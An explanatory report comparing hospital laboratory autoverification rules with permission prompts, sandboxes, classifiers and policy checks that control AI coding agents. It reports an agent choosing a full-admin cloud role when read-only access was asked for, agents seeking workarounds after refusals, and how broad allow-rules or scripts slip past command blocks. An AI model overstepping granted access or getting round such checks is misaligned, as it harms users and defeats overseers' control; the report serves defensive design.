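# Deciding which AI agent outputs may be released without human review

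## How laboratories release results unread, and how agents came to face the same decision

Autoverification is the use of computer rules to release laboratory test results before anyone reads them. Hospital laboratories have used it for decades, and where it works well, the first person to see a routine blood result is often the doctor who ordered it. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by running commands, editing files and operating other software. Anyone who uses one has to make a similar decision about which of its actions and finished outputs may go ahead before anyone checks them.

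Laboratories have published how they build their rules for releasing results without human review, how much they release this way, and how the rules fail. Much less has been published about agents. For both, this report uses "release criterion" to mean a test that an output must pass to be released without human review, and "hold" to mean a decision to stop an output and send it to a reviewer or back to the agent.

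### From the analyser to the medical record

At a large hospital in Shenyang, China, doctors who want to know how well a patient's blood clots usually order four tests together. Three measure how long the plasma takes to clot under different conditions, and the fourth measures fibrinogen, the protein that forms the clot. A machine called an analyser runs all four tests on one tube of blood and sends the four resulting numbers to the laboratory information system (LIS), the database that records which sample belongs to which patient, what the doctor ordered and what the laboratory found.

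Under manual verification, results wait until someone reads them. *Designing and validating an autoverification system of biochemical test results* (Ünlü Gül, Özcan and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual sequence, in which a technician and then a clinical biochemist look at the results before they go to the ward. The readers look for signs that the sample clotted, its red cells burst, someone used the wrong tube or labelled it with the wrong name, or the analyser drifted out of calibration. None of these errors is visible in a single number, so an experienced reader compares it with the patient's other results, with earlier ones and with any warning from the machine.

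The Shenyang laboratory used a program to do that reading. *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2019) describes how the program checks each of the four numbers against rules covering quality control, machine warnings, dangerous values, expected ranges and earlier results, then checks whether the four make sense together. If a sample passes every check, the program sends its results straight to the patient's medical record; otherwise, it holds them for a person to review. It releases nothing if the analyser's quality-control results fail or are missing for 24 hours. The median time from finished analysis to verified report fell from 41 minutes to 15.

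In Shenyang the rules are in the LIS. Many laboratories put them in middleware instead, which *Customized middleware experience in a tertiary care hospital hematology laboratory* (Roland, Yakimec and colleagues, 2022) defines as software between the analyser and the LIS. Middleware can draw on more data than the LIS usually can, and autoverification then means that the middleware passes a result along without holding it. When it holds a result, it can also show why. At the Turkish hospital studied in *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* (Çinpolat, 2026), the specialist receives the held result together with the rule that stopped it.

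A hold can also apply to a single result. The Mayo Clinic's central laboratory tests about 8,000 specimens a day. When a sample has burst red cells, which leak potassium, the laboratory's middleware holds the potassium result and releases the rest of the panel (Titus, 2022).

The last choice is when to run the rules. Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues (2025), in *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics*, distinguish a system that waits for someone on staff to press a button from one that releases each result as soon as the analysis ends. For real-time release, they consider it essential that staff can stop the process at any time.

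### Who decides what the rules are

Laboratories began checking results by computer almost as soon as they had computers. The pathologist Donald Lindberg built the first computerised laboratory information system (LIS) at the University of Missouri in the 1960s. *A scientific mind embraces medicine*, a biographical chapter, recounts that his team used the stored results for quality control straight away. Ünlü Gül and colleagues credit Lindberg with the first published algorithm for computer-assisted validation, which picked out critical results. Later, developers designed *VALAB*, an expert system, to be equivalent to validation by the laboratory director. Most laboratories built up their rules gradually. Krasowski, Davis and colleagues (2014), in *Autoverification in a core clinical chemistry laboratory at an academic medical center*, describe how a few rudimentary rules in the LIS grew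 over thirteen years into an elaborate set, mostly in middleware.

Two guidelines from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI), a non-profit body that writes laboratory standards by consensus, provide the shared framework for this practice. The earlier one, AUTO10, *Autoverification of Clinical Laboratory Test Results* (2006), covers how to write the rules as logical statements, validate them before use and revalidate them afterwards. The case for autoverification is that it saves labour and time and makes checking more consistent. Human readers apply what CLSI calls "mental algorithms", which vary from reader to reader, while a program applies the same checks to every result.

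AUTO10 sets no ready-made limits and makes the laboratory director responsible for choosing rules that suit the laboratory and its patients. AUTO15, *Autoverification of Medical Laboratory Results for Specific Disciplines* (Marquardt, Stang and colleagues, 2019), covers seven kinds of testing in detail, including chemistry, coagulation and urinalysis, but omits others, such as microbiology and transfusion medicine. It also makes the director responsible for choosing the rules. Vendors sell predefined rule sets, but Marquardt and colleagues warn that differences in instruments, software and patients can make these rules ineffective and potentially dangerous.

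Laboratories adopted autoverification more slowly than this history might suggest. When CLSI published AUTO15, committee chair William Marquardt said that most laboratories either had no autoverification or used it to release less than 60% of results. CLSI reaffirmed AUTO15 without changes in June 2025 and has archived AUTO10, which it still considers technically valid. Researchers are testing machine learning for the same decision, but conventional autoverification still uses fixed limits and logical rules, according to the review *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*.

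### From a request to a finished change

A developer might ask a coding agent to repair a program that miscalculates invoices. The agent's language model can only produce text. To do anything else, it issues a tool call, which is a structured request for an action such as opening a file or running a command. The software around the model carries out the request and returns the output, which the model uses to choose its next call. The repair might take forty calls to search the code, read three files, change one, run the tests, install a missing library and change the file again. Reading files changes nothing, but the edits and the installation are state-changing actions, meaning that they alter files, records, systems or money.

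The simplest control is a permission prompt, where the agent stops and asks the user to approve its next call. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked this way by default for a long time. *Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users* (Mboizi, 2026) explains that it could generally read files freely but might stop before modifying or moving them. Each prompt holds an action until the user reviews it. As laboratories had found with their own holds, the machine produces items faster than a person can attend to them. People who click "approve" all day also stop reading closely, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

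Another approach is a sandbox, a restricted area where commands can do little damage, so most need no approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the sandbox in Codex, the company's coding agent, which can be read-only or can also allow writing to the project's own folders. Commands that stay inside the sandbox run without review. A request to reach the network or write elsewhere needs approval from the user or a second agent. In the invoice task, the edits and tests would run freely, but downloading the library would need approval.

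The Shenyang program has no real counterpart to a sandbox. Laboratory rules are meant to separate good results from bad ones, whereas a sandbox limits the damage a mistake can do. It doesn't reduce the number of mistakes, so a wrong correction to the invoice code still passes through it.

Fixed permission rules supplement these controls. Anthropic stresses in the Claude Code documentation that the program, not the model, enforces these rules. Instructions in the prompt can influence what the model attempts but not what the program allows. For example, a user can block every call that begins with the command for deleting files. Anthropic also offers a range of modes, from one in which the agent reads and plans without editing the source files to one that skips almost every permission prompt. Auto mode falls between these. It sends tool calls to a classifier and, as Anthropic describes it,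 blocks whatever looks irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

Auto mode has been the default on several of Anthropic's paid plans since 14 August 2026, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. On those plans, agents now normally act without human review. Users also start with criteria the vendor wrote, a situation AUTO15 warns laboratory directors about. They can adjust these criteria. Claude Code lets an organisation list the systems it trusts, and Codex lets an enterprise rewrite part of the reviewer's policy.

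All of these controls apply to single actions. Approving a finished product is a separate decision. A user who approves "run the tests" has judged that the command is safe, but doesn't yet know whether the invoices will be correct. An agent can take forty harmless steps and still produce a wrong program. Conversely, an agent could repair the invoice code perfectly but copy the customer list to an outside server along the way, and no inspection of the repaired code would reveal it.

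People seem to treat large and small units of work differently. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, while the developer blog Hyrax, citing Anthropic's data, reports that they reject 39% of the plans an agent proposes. Inattention may explain some of the gap, but not all of it, because most prompts concern safe, routine commands that deserve approval.

### Four ways a release decision can turn out

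An output is either fine or it isn't, and the system either releases it or holds it.

| Outcome | Laboratory example | Agent example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct release: a sound output goes ahead | Four normal clotting results go straight to the record | The agent corrects the faulty line in the invoice code |
| Error escape: a wrong or harmful output goes ahead | A tiny clot distorts the results, but each number stays within its limits | The agent deletes a "temporary" folder that held the only copy of some data |
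| Correct hold: the system stops a wrong or harmful output | Middleware stops a potassium result from a sample with burst red cells | The program stops a command that would send a password to an unknown server |
| False hold: the system stops an output that was fine | An unusual clotting time turns out to be accurate | The program stops the download of a harmless library that the task needs |

Wang and colleagues could count all four outcomes because they ran the rules silently for two months while two people still read every sample. In May 2017 the rules would have released 10,823 samples correctly and let 5 errors escape. They held 858 samples with a real problem and 2,263 without one, so nearly three in four holds were false. The five escapes were the tiny clots in the table. Each result was acceptable on its own, and only the combination revealed the clot, much as a series of acceptable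 edits can make an unacceptable program. The laboratory added a rule about combinations, and in June the readers found no escapes among 11,257 releases.

That zero excludes any error that the readers also missed. Once the system went live, nobody read the released samples. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the error rate then became difficult to assess, and they rely instead on the fact that patients and clinicians reported no obvious mistakes in nearly two years. Nothing in the system distinguishes a correct release from a mistaken one, whereas someone examines every held sample and finds out whether the hold was necessary.

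Studies use "false positive" for opposite mistakes. For Wang and colleagues it is a sound result that the rules stopped, while for Ünlü Gül and colleagues it is a result that the rules released and a human reviewer would have rejected. The table uses plainer names to avoid this confusion, and they also fit agents. Anthropic acknowledges in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that its classifier may let some risky actions through and may occasionally block benign ones.

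### Where an agent differs from a blood test

A laboratory result has a narrow form known in advance. A clotting time, for example, is a number of seconds. If a question mark arrives instead of a number, AUTO15 advises stopping the checks at once. The laboratory can compare a number with its past results, and Wang's team had about 157,000 earlier samples from which to set limits. An agent's action can be any command that a computer accepts, and the command's wording may reveal little about its effect. OpenAI therefore advises users who pre-approve commands to choose precise ones, such as the command that runs a project's tests, over broad ones like "python". Pre-approving "python" amounts to approving nearly anything, because Python is a general programming language.

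Laboratory results and agent actions also differ in whether someone can catch a mistake before it does harm. A laboratory result goes to a clinician, who can doubt it, compare it with the patient's condition and order another test. That protection is sometimes weak. In the Vancouver laboratory that Roland and colleagues describe, middleware releases a preliminary white-cell count about an hour before the full report so that doctors can start chemotherapy sooner. When an agent runs a command that deletes a file or sends a message, the action takes effect without anyone in the clinician's position to question it. This difference is greatest for single actions that nobody can reverse. It is smaller for actions that are easy to undo, and a finished code change that waits for a colleague to accept it is much closer to a laboratory report.

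Finally, laboratory errors do not respond to the rules. The Shenyang laboratory's rule against clots did not change the clots themselves. An agent, however, takes a refusal into account when it chooses its next step. Codex explicitly instructs a refused agent not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround or indirect execution, and interrupts it after three refusals in a row or ten within the last fifty reviews. Claude Code eventually turns to the user if the agent keeps attempting blocked actions. These provisions show what the developers are guarding against, but not how often it happens.

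The Turkish hospital has a similar-looking precaution. Çinpolat explains that once the rules have held a result, any repeat of that test goes to a specialist whatever it shows, so a second measurement cannot pass by luck. This works because a repeated potassium test is recognisably the same test, whereas an agent's second attempt may look nothing like its first. For example, a rule that blocks the delete command does not stop a short Python script from removing the same files.

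## Release rules: what is checked and where the limits are set

A rule that blocks one command is easy to get round, and a single laboratory rule would not stop much on its own either. Laboratories therefore run several kinds of check on each result and release it only if it passes them all. Rimac and colleagues make this a principle in the Croatian national recommendations, where all rules carry equal weight and one violation stops the release.

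### What each layer catches

The first layer checks the analyser. Staff regularly run control samples with known contents, and if the analyser gets these wrong, every patient's result is suspect, even if it looks normal. At the hospital in Hatay, Turkey, where Ünlü Gül and colleagues work, a failed or missing control stops all releases, as it does in Shenyang. The middleware also tracks the average of recent patient results and texts staff when that average moves outside its usual range, which can reveal a slow drift between controls.

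The next check is for the analyser's error flags, which usually concern one sample or one measurement. *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule set at a Beijing hospital that includes twelve of these flags. They cover clots, short samples, unreadable barcodes, expired reagents and results outside the instrument's measuring range.

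A sample can also be unsuitable when the machine is working perfectly. Analysers measure how the serum absorbs light to estimate how much haemoglobin, bilirubin and fat it contains, and each test tolerates a different amount. *Challenges of providing biochemistry results in a patient with Evans syndrome* gives the manufacturer's cut-offs for one Beckman Coulter analyser, which block potassium results at the lowest grade of haemolysis (burst red cells), sodium at the third and cholesterol at the fourth. It also describes a patient with Evans syndrome, in which the immune system destroys the patient's own blood cells. The laboratory received 83 samples from her in 26 days, and the rules initially blocked many of the results. The usual remedy is a fresh sample, but her red cells were bursting in her bloodstream, so a fresh sample had the same problem.

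The rules then check the value itself. Each test has a range within which results may be released, and a person reviews anything outside it. A separate set of critical values marks results that need urgent treatment. In Shenyang, Wang and colleagues set the critical limit for fibrinogen at 1.00 g/L. A specialist checks any result below that, repeats the test and telephones the clinician. Rimac and colleagues recommend that critical values always go to a person, who reports them at once. The other layers hold results that may be wrong. A critical value may be accurate, but the laboratory still holds it because the stakes are high and someone has to telephone the clinician. These holds are rare, at about 2% of the total in Hatay.

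The consistency layer compares results that should fit together. Some blood tubes contain EDTA, an anticoagulant that comes as a potassium salt and binds calcium. If it gets into a chemistry sample, potassium rises and calcium falls. Çinpolat describes a rule that holds results when potassium is above 7 mmol/L and calcium is below 8 mg/dL. A sample that has stood too long also has high potassium, but with little haemolysis and with low glucose, because its living cells have used up the sugar.

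Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination*, added nine such checks to the rules at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai, each of which points to a likely fault. Sodium divided by chloride should lie between 1.33 and 1.46, and a value outside that range suggests that the electrodes are ageing. Creatinine divided by urea should lie between 7 and 35, and a low ratio often means that a drug has interfered with the creatinine test. The rules also include a few strict logical relations. For example, direct bilirubin can't exceed total bilirubin, because it is part of the total. If a report breaks one of these relations, not even a person may release it until staff have found the fault and rerun the test.

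The ten logical rules used in Beijing are based on physiology. The pituitary gland produces TSH, a hormone that stimulates the thyroid, and thyroid hormones suppress TSH. If TSH and thyroid hormones are both high, either the patient has an unusual disorder or something has interfered with a test. In one week these rules flagged 75 of 5,668 specimens, and endocrinologists agreed that none of the 75 fitted normal thyroid regulation.

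Most rule sets also include a delta check, which compares a result with the same patient's previous one. Zhu and colleagues use it to relax slightly the principle that a report must pass every check, letting a report skip the ordinary limit check when there is a previous result to compare it with.

When a result must pass every layer, a new rule can only add holds, and some of them will be false. If ten rules each stopped 2% of sound results, independently of one another, reviewers would receive about 18% of all sound results (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Real rules overlap, which makes this share smaller. In Beijing, the pass rates for the five thyroid tests ranged from 83.2% to 91.4%. If the failures had been independent, about 56% of specimens with all five tests would have passed. The actual pass rate was 75.2% of all specimens, presumably because abnormal results tend to occur together in the same patients.

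Darci Block, who co-directs the Mayo Clinic's central laboratory, wants rules to hold results that a technologist can act on, for example by checking for a clot or repeating the test (Titus, 2022). This is a useful way to judge whether a rule is worthwhile, because holding any other result may only delay it.

### Where the limits come from

Rimac and colleagues list nine ways to set a limit range, including published values, the range the instrument can measure and the consensus of the staff who review results. Ünlü Gül and colleagues compared three methods on the same data from 30 tests. The first used the manufacturer's reference range, which describes healthy people. The second widened that range by the total allowable error, the largest measurement error that an external quality scheme tolerates. The third used the 2nd to the 98th percentile of the laboratory's own results from 2019.

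| Share of results released in Hatay | Reference range | Range plus allowable error | 2nd to 98th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 tests | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| ALT, a liver enzyme | 88% | 92% | 92% |
| Potassium | 64% | 68% | 68% |
| LDL cholesterol | 42% | 63% | 93% |
| Iron | 52% | 54% | 90% |

The overall release rates are similar, but the rates for some individual tests differ widely. Many hospital patients have LDL cholesterol outside the healthy range, so if the limits are set at the reference range, most of their results are held for review even though the laboratory has made no error. Çinpolat's hospital instead set its limits by adding the allowable error to the levels at which doctors make treatment decisions, and it released 97.7% of LDL results.

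Percentile limits largely determine in advance what share of results will be held. By definition, about 96% of past results lie between the 2nd and 98th percentiles, so if the mix of patients stays the same, the limit check will hold about 4%. These will be the most unusual results, which aren't necessarily the wrong ones.

Ünlü Gül and colleagues tested their logic on 720 simulated cases, then ran it on 194,520 past patient reports. The number of individual results is 3,188,095 in their abstract but 2,025,948 in the body of the paper and the table of pass rates. Seven reviewers also read 328 reports, of which the system had released 255 and held 73. Each reviewer agreed with the system on 79% to 88% of them.

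Some of that agreement is due to chance, because most reports are unremarkable and two readers who pass nearly everything will usually agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement. One reviewer agreed with the system on 83% of reports when chance alone would have produced 72%, which gives a kappa of 0.39. The highest of the seven kappas was 0.63.

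Ünlü Gül and colleagues take these figures as evidence that the system is valid. I put less weight on them because the reviewers differed so much. One would have held 33 of the 328 reports and another 95, so no rule set could match both. The reports were also old, so nobody could rerun a doubtful sample to find out who was right.

 

Wider limits also let more errors through, and Zhu and colleagues measured how many. Experienced staff had set Zhongshan's original, strict limits by judgement in 2012. The new limits came from 113,956 past reports, and the ranges for the ordinary limit checks ran from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile. A panel of experts from 20 hospitals then read 20,996 reports and judged that 1,808 should be stopped.

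The old system released 49.5% of the reports, including 203 that the panel would have stopped (escapes). The new one released 73.9%, including 442 escapes. False holds fell from 8,997 to 4,119, or about 20 fewer for each additional escape. Overall agreement with the panel rose from 56.2% to 78.3%, but that measure counts an escape and a false hold as equally bad. The share of the panel's stops that the rules missed more than doubled, from 11% to 24%, though Zhu and colleagues call the effectiveness of the two systems comparable. Nearly all of the change came from the limits, since a version with the new limits and the old framework already had 412 escapes and 4,780 false holds.

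Percentile limits can also be too tight. Gao and colleagues set theirs to the interval containing 99% of their patients' results. For the thyroid hormone T3, the upper limit was 1.65 ng/mL, but the reference interval extends to 1.92, so the system was holding some normal results. After the team adjusted the limits for three hormones to match the reference intervals, the pass rate rose from 75.2% to 77.8%. Limit violations still caused 70.0% of the remaining holds, while delta checks caused 26.0%, instrument and quality-control alerts 3.6%, and the logical rules 0.4%.

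A single fixed limit can reject results unnecessarily. Burst red cells add to the measured level of AST, another liver enzyme, but this matters less when the level is already high. The Mayo laboratory therefore allowed more haemolysis when the AST result was higher. Titus reports that rejections fell from 8.1% to 1.5%, which avoided 708 repeat collections in about a year.

### A layered rule set for an agent

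An agent needs different checks, but they can work in the same way. Each layer can hold an action, but none can release it alone. Five layers cover most of what needs checking: whether the tools are working properly, what type of action it is, whether it can be reversed, its size and target, and whether it is consistent with the request.

**Faulty tools.** If a test program reports success even when the test fails, or the backup service is down, every decision that relies on it is suspect. It is sensible to hold everything that depends on the faulty tool, as with a failed control sample. The same caution applies when the checking software can't complete a check. Claude Code, for example, asks the user about any command it can't fully parse, which according to Anthropic always includes commands longer than 10,000 characters.

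**Type of action.** Claude Code has a built-in list of read-only commands that run without a prompt, but a command's name doesn't always show whether it is read-only. For example, `find` searches for files, but with the option `-delete` it also deletes the files it finds. A single line can also combine a harmless command with a destructive one. OpenAI's *Rules* explains that Codex splits simple combinations into separate commands, judges each one and applies the strictest decision.

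**Reversibility.** Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes of action, each with a default policy.

| Class | What recovery would take | Default policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because the action changes nothing | Act |
| R1 | The agent can restore the exact earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2 | A further action gives an acceptable equivalent at a known cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
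| R3 | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | Nothing can recall the effect or compensate for it | Never act autonomously |

They applied the scheme to 536 tools that agents can call and put 115 of the 203 that change something in R4. These ratings are drafts. One of the two authors reviewed a sample with AI assistance, and only 75 of the 148 reviewed ratings matched the draft. Most of the others were stricter.

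An undo command doesn't by itself make an action reversible. Waghmare and Sufi count an action as reversible only if there is a full record of the earlier state, authority to restore it without anyone's help, and no outsider who has already seen or acted on the change. Their experiments show that people's later work matters too. When an agent edited a file and a colleague then edited another paragraph, restoring the saved copy returned the file to exactly its state before the agent's edit, which also erased the colleague's work.

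The other layers can also be stricter when the work can't be reversed. When there is doubt about whether the evidence supports an action, *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) proposes monitoring if the work is reversible and escalation if it isn't.

**Size and target.** This layer corresponds most closely to a laboratory's limit ranges. It can cap the amount of a payment or the number of records an agent may change, and list the places where the agent may send data. An operator could base the cap on past actions, as Zhongshan did with past results, but as with those results, a payment of ordinary size can still be wrong. Claude Code's classifier also checks whether code is going to a public, private or trusted repository, since an upload that is routine for one repository can be a leak in another. As a counterpart to critical values, Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending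 code or secrets to an outside party, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

Release rules can check whether an action matches the request. Anthropic describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing data. Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and the classifier stopped it. Granting a role may be routine, but this one gave more access than the person had asked for.

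*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around this kind of check. Before the agent starts, a language model reads only the user's request and the tool documentation, and writes a policy for that task. Software then compares every proposed action with the policy. If the task is a refund, a simple list of permitted tools would have to include the tool that sends money, which the agent could then use to send any amount to any account. A Sapien policy can require the agent to read the transactions first, and then to send money only to a sender and in an amount that appear in them.

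Tiffany and colleagues tested the policies assuming that an attacker fully controlled the agent. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of mostly short tasks, the policies ruled out 93% to 95% of attacks, compared with 83% to 87% for lists of permitted tools. On Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks, they ruled out 62% to 85%, about twice as many as the lists did. The policies reduced the number of completed AgentDojo tasks by one to five out of 97. Some of these losses were false holds, as when one policy required "London Luxury Hotel" but the database had "London Luxury".

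### One refund through the layers

Suppose the faulty invoice program charged a customer €584 instead of €500. The owner asks an agent to refund the overcharge. The operator has approved a budget for refunds of up to €200 each, only to accounts that have paid the company before.

The agent reads the billing records and proposes to send €84 to the account that paid. The payment service is working and the records are up to date. The refund moves money, so it can't pass as a simple read. If the operator treats small refunds as R2, the budget covers it. The amount and account are within the limits and match the records, so the refund goes ahead. Small changes to the proposal produce different results.

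| Proposed action | Decision | Layer that decides |
|---|---|---|
| €84 to the account that paid | Release | None objects |
| €84 again, after the payment service timed out | Hold | Health of the tools: the first payment may have gone through |
| €840 to the account that paid | Hold | Size: the amount exceeds €200 |
| €84 to an account number found in an email | Hold | Target: the account has never paid the company |
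| €48 to the account that paid | Hold | Consistency: the overcharge was €84 |

The €48 refund is small, affordable and addressed to the right person, so only the consistency layer catches it. That check works only if the software calculates the overcharge from the billing records. If it used the agent's own figure, the refund would match that figure and pass, even though both were wrong.

A release also has to lapse when the facts change. In a claims example in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, revising the amount to $7,200 triggers a new decision, which stops a payment that an earlier decision had allowed. None of the layers catches the error if the owner names the wrong customer. Tiffany and colleagues say that Sapien doesn't check whether the request itself is correct, and that catching users' own mistakes needs a separate confirmation step.

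### When a rule is too broad

A laboratory limit that is too wide weakens one layer of checks and leaves the others in place. The permission rules people write for agents often lack this backup. In Claude Code, a command that matches a user's allow-rule runs without a prompt unless it also matches an ask or deny rule, so one broad allow-rule can remove nearly all the protection.

Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for the shell, the program that runs typed commands. It also found that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which permit almost as much. If those are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who had written a rule had written one this broad. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

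OpenAI saw the same habit among its own staff. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a "sizable minority" of internal users allowed every command beginning with "python". They attribute this to the friction of approving mundane network calls and simple scripts. Zhongshan's staff had a similar problem with limits that held back half their reports. They used past data to loosen the limits and had a panel count the additional escapes. A developer who allows every "python" command gets no such count.

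Some rules are broader than they look. `git log *` allows only commands that display a project's history, but `git * main` also matches commands with an option that makes git run any program the agent names. Rules can also be too narrow. Anthropic gives the example of a rule meant to let the download tool `curl` reach only GitHub, which fails to match a GitHub address that begins with "https" instead of "http". Anthropic calls such patterns "fragile".

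In auto mode, Claude Code now ignores allow-rules broad enough to let arbitrary code run, so the commands they would have allowed go to the classifier. The rules stay in the user's settings and apply again when the user switches to another mode.

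## Delta checks: comparing a new result with the last one

Because a fixed limit has to suit every patient, it can pass a result that is ordinary for most people but very unlikely for the patient named on the tube. A delta check catches some of these results by comparing each new result with the patient's previous one.

The check is mainly meant to catch errors made before the tube reaches the analyser. Someone may put one patient's label on another patient's blood, or draw the sample too close to a drip, so that the fluid contaminates and dilutes it. The analyser still measures what is in the tube accurately, so its control samples show no fault.

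Nosanchuk and Gottmann proposed delta checks in 1974 as a way to find misidentified specimens, according to *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks* (Hong, Cho and colleagues, 2020). Ladenson then computerized the comparison. The principle has hardly changed since, but barcoded labels and automated handling have made specimen swaps rarer, and Hong and colleagues think the check is now more useful for noticing changes in a patient's condition. Many laboratories do not use delta checks, including 70 of the 118 in the Croatian survey *The concurrence of the current postanalytical phase management with the national recommendations*.

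When a delta check holds a result, *Post-analytical laboratory work* (Lenicek Krleza, Honovic and colleagues, 2019) recommends that staff read the patient's clinical data, retest both the current and the previous sample, and look for clots, burst cells and labelling mistakes. If none of that explains the change, they should check the analyser.

### How large a change is too large

The usual measure is the percentage change:

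change (%) = (current result − previous result) / previous result × 100

Some laboratories use the plain difference instead, and some divide either figure by the time between the two samples.

Two results from a healthy person will differ even if nothing has happened, because analysers are slightly imprecise and the body's chemistry varies from day to day. The reference change value (RCV) is the smallest difference that these two kinds of variation are unlikely to explain:

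RCV = √2 × z × √(CVa² + CVi²)

CVa, the analytical coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of repeated measurements of the same material, as a percentage of their mean. A laboratory calculates it from its own control samples. CVi is the equivalent figure for one person's results over time, which laboratories usually take from published studies of healthy people. If the two sources of variation are independent, their variances add, so √(CVa² + CVi²) is the standard deviation of a single result around that person's usual level. A delta check compares two such results, which doubles the variance and multiplies the standard deviation by √2. The number of standard deviations that the rule allows is z. A z of 1.96 lets through 95% of chance differences, and 2.58 lets through 99%.

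Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Establishment and application of autoverification system for HbA1c testing*, worked this out for HbA1c at Peking Union Medical College Hospital in Beijing. HbA1c is the share of a patient's haemoglobin that has glucose attached, and it reflects blood sugar over the previous two to three months. Their analyser's CVa was 2% and the published CVi was 1.2%, so at 99% confidence:

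RCV = √2 × 2.58 × √(2² + 1.2²) ≈ 8.5%

They compared this limit with a simpler one that holds any result more than 0.5 percentage points from the last. The two limits hold different results because 8.5% of a high value is a bigger change than 8.5% of a low one. A rise from 8.0% to 8.6% is 0.6 points but only a 7.5% relative change, so only the fixed limit holds it. Only the relative limit holds a rise from 5.0% to 5.45%, which is a 9% change but just 0.45 points.

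Of the roughly 48,000 results in the same validation data, 98.8% passed the percentage limit and 95.4% passed the fixed one. The difference came from 1,618 patients whose HbA1c had changed by more than 0.5 points but less than 8.5%. Of these patients, 82.3% had diabetes or prediabetes, and their blood sugar may really have changed that much. Gao and colleagues therefore chose the percentage limit.

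The delta check was one part of a system that also had analyser flags, a reporting range of 4.5% to 7.5%, and a rule comparing HbA1c with fasting glucose. Each delta limit was tried with two versions of the glucose rule.

| Share of results released | Delta limit of 8.5% | Delta limit of 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose rule based on the cut-offs for diagnosing diabetes | 80.6% | 78.8% |
| Glucose rule based on the laboratory's own past results | 83.7% | 81.3% |

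In the best of the four, the delta check stopped 1.09% of results and the glucose rule stopped 14.15%. Gao and colleagues call the RCV more powerful than the fixed limit, but they had no known errors to test either rule on. Their figures show how much manual review each rule saves, but a rule can also reduce review by missing more errors.

Hospital results also exceed the RCV more often than its formula predicts. With z at 2.58, only about 1% of stable patients should exceed the limit. But when a laboratory in Ankara applied a 99% limit of 19% to creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear, 17% of results exceeded it in a week when frequent control samples had shown no fault. Hong and colleagues calculated limits for 17 tests at a hospital in Seoul, ranging from 4.4% for sodium to 136% for direct bilirubin. Among inpatients, the 99% limit for glucose would have held 35% of repeat results,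 compared with 2.5% under the hospital's existing rule.

The reference change value (RCV) formula holds for healthy people, but hospital patients are ill, and doctors are treating them to change their results. An RCV can show that a change is too large to be noise, but not whether it came from a laboratory error or from the patient getting better or worse.

Hong and colleagues reduced the holds by ignoring pairs in which both results were normal, which cut the rate for cholesterol in inpatients from 13.2% to 2.3%. This is a reasonable way to find patients whose condition has changed, but it can miss a swap between two healthy patients' samples because both results still look normal.

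### Forty-three known errors

In *Estimation of change limits (deltacheck) in clinical laboratory* (2021), Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro had known errors to work with and started with a year of inpatient results from Bellvitge University Hospital, near Barcelona. They calculated the percentage change between each patient's consecutive results for 19 measurements and set the limits at the 5th and 95th percentiles. The limits ranged from ±4% for sodium to −54% and +144% for the liver enzyme AST. Limits set this way already allow for illness and treatment.

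They then applied the limits to 43 reports that the laboratory knew were wrong. Drip fluid had contaminated 31 of the samples, and 12 had the wrong patient's label. Potassium was the best single test, catching 64% of the errors in the reports that included it. A combination of five tests caught all 43.

| Test | Contaminated samples caught | Mislabelled samples caught |
|---|---|---|
| Potassium | 21 of 30 | 6 of 12 |
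| Albumin | 9 of 18 | 5 of 5 |
| Creatinine | 15 of 31 | 10 of 12 |
| Glucose | 21 of 31 | 3 of 12 |
| Haemoglobin | 17 of 30 | 6 of 12 |

The checks caught all 43 errors, but the laboratory's ordinary review had already found every one of them. The sample therefore leaves out the errors that reviewers overlook, which a new check most needs to find. Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro also acknowledge that they didn't measure false alarms. Each limit is set to stop about 10% of ordinary changes. If the five tests were independent, about 41% of sound reports with all five would trigger at least one alarm (1 − 0.9⁵). Overlap between the tests would lower that share, but reviewers would still have a lot of reports to read.

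Even these limits let a typical contaminated sample through. Maucione, McLamb and colleagues (2026), in *Identification of IV fluid contamination in complete blood counts*, trained a model to find diluted samples in hindsight from three consecutive blood counts. Dilution lowers all the counts together, and they rebound in the next properly drawn sample. At two US institutions in 2024, the model marked about 2% of the inpatient counts that had both an earlier and a later result. All the marked counts had gone into the medical record as plain numbers with no comment. The model found only 35% to 40% of the diluted samples that experts had identified, so the true share of diluted samples is probably higher than 2%.

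The typical marked sample was 13% to 14% drip fluid. Bellvitge's lower limit for haemoglobin is −18%, so such a sample would pass if the patient's haemoglobin was otherwise steady. With slightly more dilution, the check could pass the diluted sample and hold the sound one that follows. For example, if 17% dilution lowers haemoglobin from 100 to 83 g/L, the result passes. If the next sample is undiluted and measures 100 g/L, the rise is 20.5%, which exceeds the upper limit of +20%, so the laboratory holds that result.

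### Why most alarms are false

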